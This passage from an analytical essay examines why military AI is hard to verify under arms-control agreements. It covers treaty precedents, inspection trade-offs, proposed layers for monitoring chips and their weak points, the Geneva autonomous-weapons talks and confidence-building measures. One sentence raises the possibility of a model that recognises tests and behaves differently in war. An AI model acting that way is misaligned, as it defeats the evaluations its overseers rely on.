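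The inspectors can take samples. To protect a company's secrets, they can set their instruments to report only chemicals relevant to the treaty, so they learn whether a tank contains a nerve agent but not the recipe for the company's pesticide.

Even the Chemical Weapons Convention's verification system has failed. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, yet international investigators concluded that its air force dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun in 2017. Any member may demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member state, but none has ever done so.

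The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. Negotiators later spent more than six years on a system of inspections. In 2001 the United States rejected their draft, arguing that it wouldn't catch cheats and would expose American biodefence work and companies' secrets.

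Biological laboratories are difficult to inspect because the same equipment can grow a vaccine or a weapon, and a laboratory can destroy its stocks before a visit, then regrow them from a tiny sample. Both problems are worse with military AI. An army can copy a model in seconds and doesn't need a laboratory to do it.

### How much an inspection gives away

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), explain the American objection as a general trade-off. An inspection open enough to catch cheating may also expose weaknesses that a rival could exploit in war. If no inspection is both revealing enough for one side and safe enough for the other, they won't reach an agreement, even if both would be better off with fewer weapons.

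Iraq had reason to fear this kind of exposure in the 1990s. In 1999, a month after the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the United Nations weapons inspections there to eavesdrop on the Iraqi leadership.

A simple calculation shows how good an inspection has to be. Let *p* be the chance that it catches a violation, *G* the gain from cheating without being caught, and *C* the cost of being caught. Cheating has an expected gain of (1 − *p*)*G* and an expected cost of *pC*, so it does not pay if

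*p* > *G* / (*G* + *C*).

If a state would gain as much from cheating undetected as it would lose from being caught, inspectors need to catch just over half of all violations. If the gain is four times the loss, they need to catch more than 80%. Leaders who believe that the fastest adopter of AI will win the next war will put the gain very high, so they would demand very intrusive inspections of their rivals.

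States would also have unusually good reasons to refuse such inspections of their own systems. An enemy who can study a targeting model can look for its mistakes, for example by testing which paint patterns make it overlook a tank. A neutron reading did not help anyone defeat an SS-25 missile, but a close look at a model could show an enemy how to make the weapon useless.

### What inspectors would see in a model

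A model that refuses to fire on civilians has much the same-looking weights as one that would fire. Fujimoto and Benz write that nuclear inspections rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check against an objective standard, but they find no comparable way to detect in advance that an AI system will do harm.

An inspector could at least compare a hash, or fingerprint, of the weights with the one the owner declared, without reading the weights. But the inspector can't tell from the hash what the model does, and fixing a trivial fault changes the hash as completely as removing every restriction.

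Letting a rival run the model would reveal more about its behaviour, but would also let the rival probe it for weaknesses. Even then, a model that recognises tests could behave differently in a war.

An inspector also can't easily tell a military model from a civilian one. Software that counts lorries in a car park can count them in an army depot, and a language model that plans deliveries for a supermarket can plan them for a tank division. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argued in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that arms control is hardest for technologies like these, which are spread throughout the economy and have military versions that are difficult to distinguish from civilian ones. Inspectors then have to look at a lot of innocent activity to find violations.

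An army can also change software quickly. Suppose a drone's recognition model takes up 10 megabytes, about as much as a few photographs. Over a link that carries 10 megabits a second, the army could send a replacement in eight seconds. Even if inspectors checked all 300 drones in a unit, the unit could have different software in every one within hours of the inspection.

Negotiations have a similar problem with speed. The talks that led to the INF Treaty began in 1981 and took six years, with an interruption. Armies would replace their AI models many times in that period. Fujimoto and Benz add that governments built the first nuclear weapons themselves, whereas private companies lead AI development and may give less weight to national interests. A treaty would have to bind these companies through their governments.

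### Six ways to watch large-scale AI

Training a large AI model leaves physical traces because it takes thousands of specialised chips, which use a lot of electricity and sit in buildings that satellites can photograph. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) builds on this, drawing on earlier research and interviews with 18 experts. It looks at rules for AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months, including possible military limits.

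They divide the inspectors' task into four parts:

1. confirm that the owner produced a declared model in the way it says
2. confirm that the model has the properties the agreement requires, such as a particular test result
3. account for all the work done in known data centres
4. make sure that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips.

They propose six "layers" of verification for these tasks. Each layer should provide evidence of compliance by itself if fully developed, but each has a fairly obvious weak point.

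| Layer | What it observes | What it needs | How a state might evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside the chips | The software a chip runs and traces of its work | Chips whose design both sides have checked, which may mean replacing older ones | Have the manufacturer build in a hidden flaw |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Devices that both sides trust, and a way to match the data with the declared work | Add a connection that bypasses the tap |
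| Analog sensors, such as power meters | How hard the chips are working | Tamper-proof sensors and a small trusted computer to repeat samples of the declared work | Exaggerate how much power the declared work uses |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees know | Safe ways to report, and protection from the employees' own government | Use a few people chosen for their loyalty |
| Interviews with staff | Whether different people's accounts agree | Access to the right people | Rehearse the answers |
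| National intelligence | Intercepted messages, agents' reports and computer files | Spies and equipment, but not the other state's consent | Isolate the site and plant false information |

The sealed FlexHEG hardware is one form of network tap. Baker and colleagues expect that some taps and sensors could be added to existing chips, so states would not have to wait years for new ones. But states could probably get around all three technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems. For instance, nobody yet has a reliable way to use the data passing between chips to prove that the chips did only the declared work.

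Even a small error in estimates from power meters can hide a lot of computing. Suppose inspectors use the meters to estimate the work done by a data centre's 10,000 chips to within 5%. Over 90 days, the owner could hide as much work as 500 chips can do in that time, or 45,000 chip-days. If training a drone's recognition model takes eight chips one week, or 56 chip-days, the owner could train about 800 such models without the meters revealing it. A 5% error would be far too small to hide the training of another model as large as the declared one.

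Whistleblowing needs no new technology, but it depends on how many people know the secret. If each person who knows about a violation has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, a project with 200 such people has an 87% chance of being exposed that year. With 20 people, the chance is 18%. If AI did more of the research, fewer people would need to know, which would make violations easier to hide and secret loyalties easier to plant. A small, loyal staff would also weaken interviews and intelligence work, so whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence are less independent of each other than the technical layers are.

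A state that is cheating may refuse to let inspectors in. Baker and colleagues suggest treating the refusal itself as a violation, as in nuclear inspections. This helps only if other states are willing to act on the violation.

They also warn that the devices might leak secrets and, like other hardware that can enforce rules, might concentrate power. Even if inspectors could confirm with certainty that a model met a technical rule, people might still not know whether the rule made the world safer.

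### Monitoring only military chips

A narrower proposal from 2026 would monitor only the computing power that states use for military AI. Companies would not have to open their data centres to foreign inspectors, and inspectors would have fewer sites to watch. A limit on military chips could also restrict how many planning agents or intelligence models an army runs at once, because large models need these chips to run as well as to train.

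But an army can have a company train its model in a civilian data centre and then copy the weights. It can also rent civilian chips in a crisis, and the US military already relies on commercial cloud providers. Inspectors checking a limit on military chips would therefore learn little about a country's total capacity for military AI unless they could also see some civilian computing. The plan would also concentrate inspections on the data centres that armed forces most want to keep secret, so it would ease one side of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off by worsening the other.

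It would work best as a limit on peacetime preparations. Moving a large military operation to civilian data centres takes some time and leaves signs, such as new secure connections and staff, which could give a rival some warning.

### Which limits another state could check

Whether verification is possible depends much more on the particular limit than on whether the agreement is about "military AI".

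| Limit | Could a rival check it? |
|---|---|
| No training run above an agreed size | Probably, if researchers can make the taps and sensors reliable |
| A maximum number of chips in declared military data centres | Yes, with regular visits, but not the use of chips elsewhere |
| A maximum number of large uncrewed ships or aircraft | Mostly, with satellites and visits to bases |
| Drones carry only a declared targeting model | On the day of the inspection, but not afterwards |
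| No training of small models to recognise people | No, because the work needs too few chips |
| A person approves every strike | Not from outside, though records might provide evidence later |
| A drone's rules of engagement allow fire only at military vehicles | Not yet |

Rules of engagement are instructions on when a force may shoot. In a drone they may amount to a few lines in a settings file, which an operator can change between flights, so an inspection may not show which rules the drone will follow later. Other states would also learn little about the rules by watching the drone, because one that attacks a lorry may have permission to attack all lorries or may have mistaken this one for a tank.

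States could still collect evidence about particular strikes. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, 2013) suggests that each army keep a sealed record of the human decision behind every attack and deposit the record's digital fingerprint with an international body. If a strike looked suspicious, the body could request that record and check it against the fingerprint, without the army having to reveal its other secrets. But an unaltered record can still be misleading, because an officer who approved 340 attacks in a day would have valid records for all of them despite having had little time to consider each one.

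### The Geneva talks

Diplomats have mostly discussed rules for using autonomous weapons, and these rules are among the hardest to verify. The main talks have taken place in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and incendiary bombs. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts met there for 30 days to draft the elements of a possible agreement.

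The GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* (December 2025) would ban the use of autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war. It also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under the draft, states should limit the types of targets, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and make sure that people can switch the weapon off in time. A weapon counts as autonomous even if a person has set the parameters of its target, so the definition would cover a drone like the one that hit Zaporizhzhia.

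The draft convention does not provide for inspectors. Each state would review its own weapons and investigate its own incidents, and sharing information about the reviews would be voluntary. The convention would therefore depend on the same kind of internal legal review that armies already conduct in secret. It also does not apply to riots and other internal disturbances, so it would not normally cover a general who used drones against demonstrators at home.

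The experts adopted their final report by consensus on September 4, 2026. At a meeting the following week, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced last-minute changes and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Russia welcomed the report but saw no convincing case for new restrictions. Russia agreed that humans should control these weapons, but wanted each state to decide how. Even perfect inspections could not verify compliance with such a rule, because there would be no common standard to check against.

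The convention's members then held their review conference from November 16 to 21. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations on binding rules. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. The convention decides by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a proposal.

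*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text became weaker through the last night. At about 2 a.m. the draft still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone. Løvold, who works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, blames both Russia and the United States, though his account of the final hours is mostly about Russia.

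States agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 but did not decide whether it would be binding. The UN's disarmament chief called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". A treaty remains possible, but Russia or the United States can still block it in 2028.

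### Forums without a veto

No country has a veto in the UN General Assembly. The Assembly first adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions. In 2026, 163 states supported another, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. These resolutions aren't binding, but a majority could use the Assembly to start treaty negotiations, as one did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

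Supporters of a ban could also negotiate outside the UN. When the Geneva talks produced only weak limits on landmines in 1996, a group of states led by Canada wrote its own treaty within about a year. More than 160 countries joined and many destroyed their stocks, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out. Several members bordering Russia, including Finland and Poland, announced in 2025 that they would leave because they wanted mines for defence. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could influence states that did not join, but it would not reassure a country whose main rival refused to sign.

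The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) cover military AI more broadly, including decision-support systems. The Netherlands hosted the first in February 2023, and both the United States and China endorsed its general call for responsible use. About 60 countries supported a more detailed "blueprint for action" at the second, in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third, in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final list of principles, but the United States and China both declined.

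The United States had launched a Political Declaration on military AI at the first summit. More than 50 states have endorsed it, promising to review weapons for legality, test them for their intended uses, and be able to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. Russia and China have not joined, and the declaration has no inspectors or penalties. It may be most useful within the armed forces of the states that endorsed it, where officials who want more testing can cite their government's promise.

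### The end of New START

Verification has also declined for nuclear weapons, which inspectors know how to count. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. It had limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023.

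The treaty's expiry ends a working arrangement in which the two countries exchanged data and gave every missile an identifying number, and experienced inspectors will retire or move to other jobs. It doesn't make AI any harder to inspect, but it weakens the hope that better technology would be enough for an agreement on AI, because the two governments had reliable methods for checking missiles and still stopped using them.

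Relations can also improve quickly. Baker and colleagues point out that frightening events such as the Cuban missile crisis have led even bitter rivals to cooperate. If a serious accident with military AI had the same effect, governments would probably have to use whatever verification methods already worked. That is a good reason to develop and test them before there is any prospect of a treaty.

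### Promises without inspectors

States sometimes keep promises that nobody verifies. In 1995 they agreed in the Geneva convention to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently. Armies had hardly begun to use such weapons, and although the ban has no inspection system, no army is known to have made them a regular part of its arsenal since. An unverified rule can last if each side sees little to gain from breaking it (a small *G* in the earlier formula).

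The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that states can break unverified bans. Autonomous weapons also look much more useful than blinding lasers, particularly where jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot. A state that gave them up because a rival promised to do the same could be left at a serious military disadvantage. Unverified rules are therefore more promising for conduct that harms the army engaging in it, such as fielding weapons that attack their own side or start fights that nobody ordered.

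Another option is confidence-building measures, which try to reduce danger through openness and cooperation instead of limits on weapons. Fujimoto and Benz think these may suit AI better for now because governments are still working out what they want from the technology. One model is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. American and Soviet warships had been harassing each other and sometimes colliding, so the two navies agreed on signals and safe distances and met every year to discuss violations. They needed no inspectors because each crew could see what the other ship was doing.

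Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous vehicles in *AI and International Stability* (2021). States might agree on how an uncrewed ship should behave near a foreign one, or agree to keep autonomous weapons out of certain areas. A rival can observe both with radar and cameras, without access to the software. States could also describe their testing methods to each other, although an army would be unwise to publish the results for a particular weapon.

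The AI safety channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up could carry warnings about accidents. If a faulty update sent an armed drone across a border, a call within minutes might persuade the other side not to shoot back, but a government that had planned the intrusion could make the same call. The warning would be more believable if the army had deposited digital fingerprints of its software and flight orders with a neutral body beforehand, and then released the originals for that flight.
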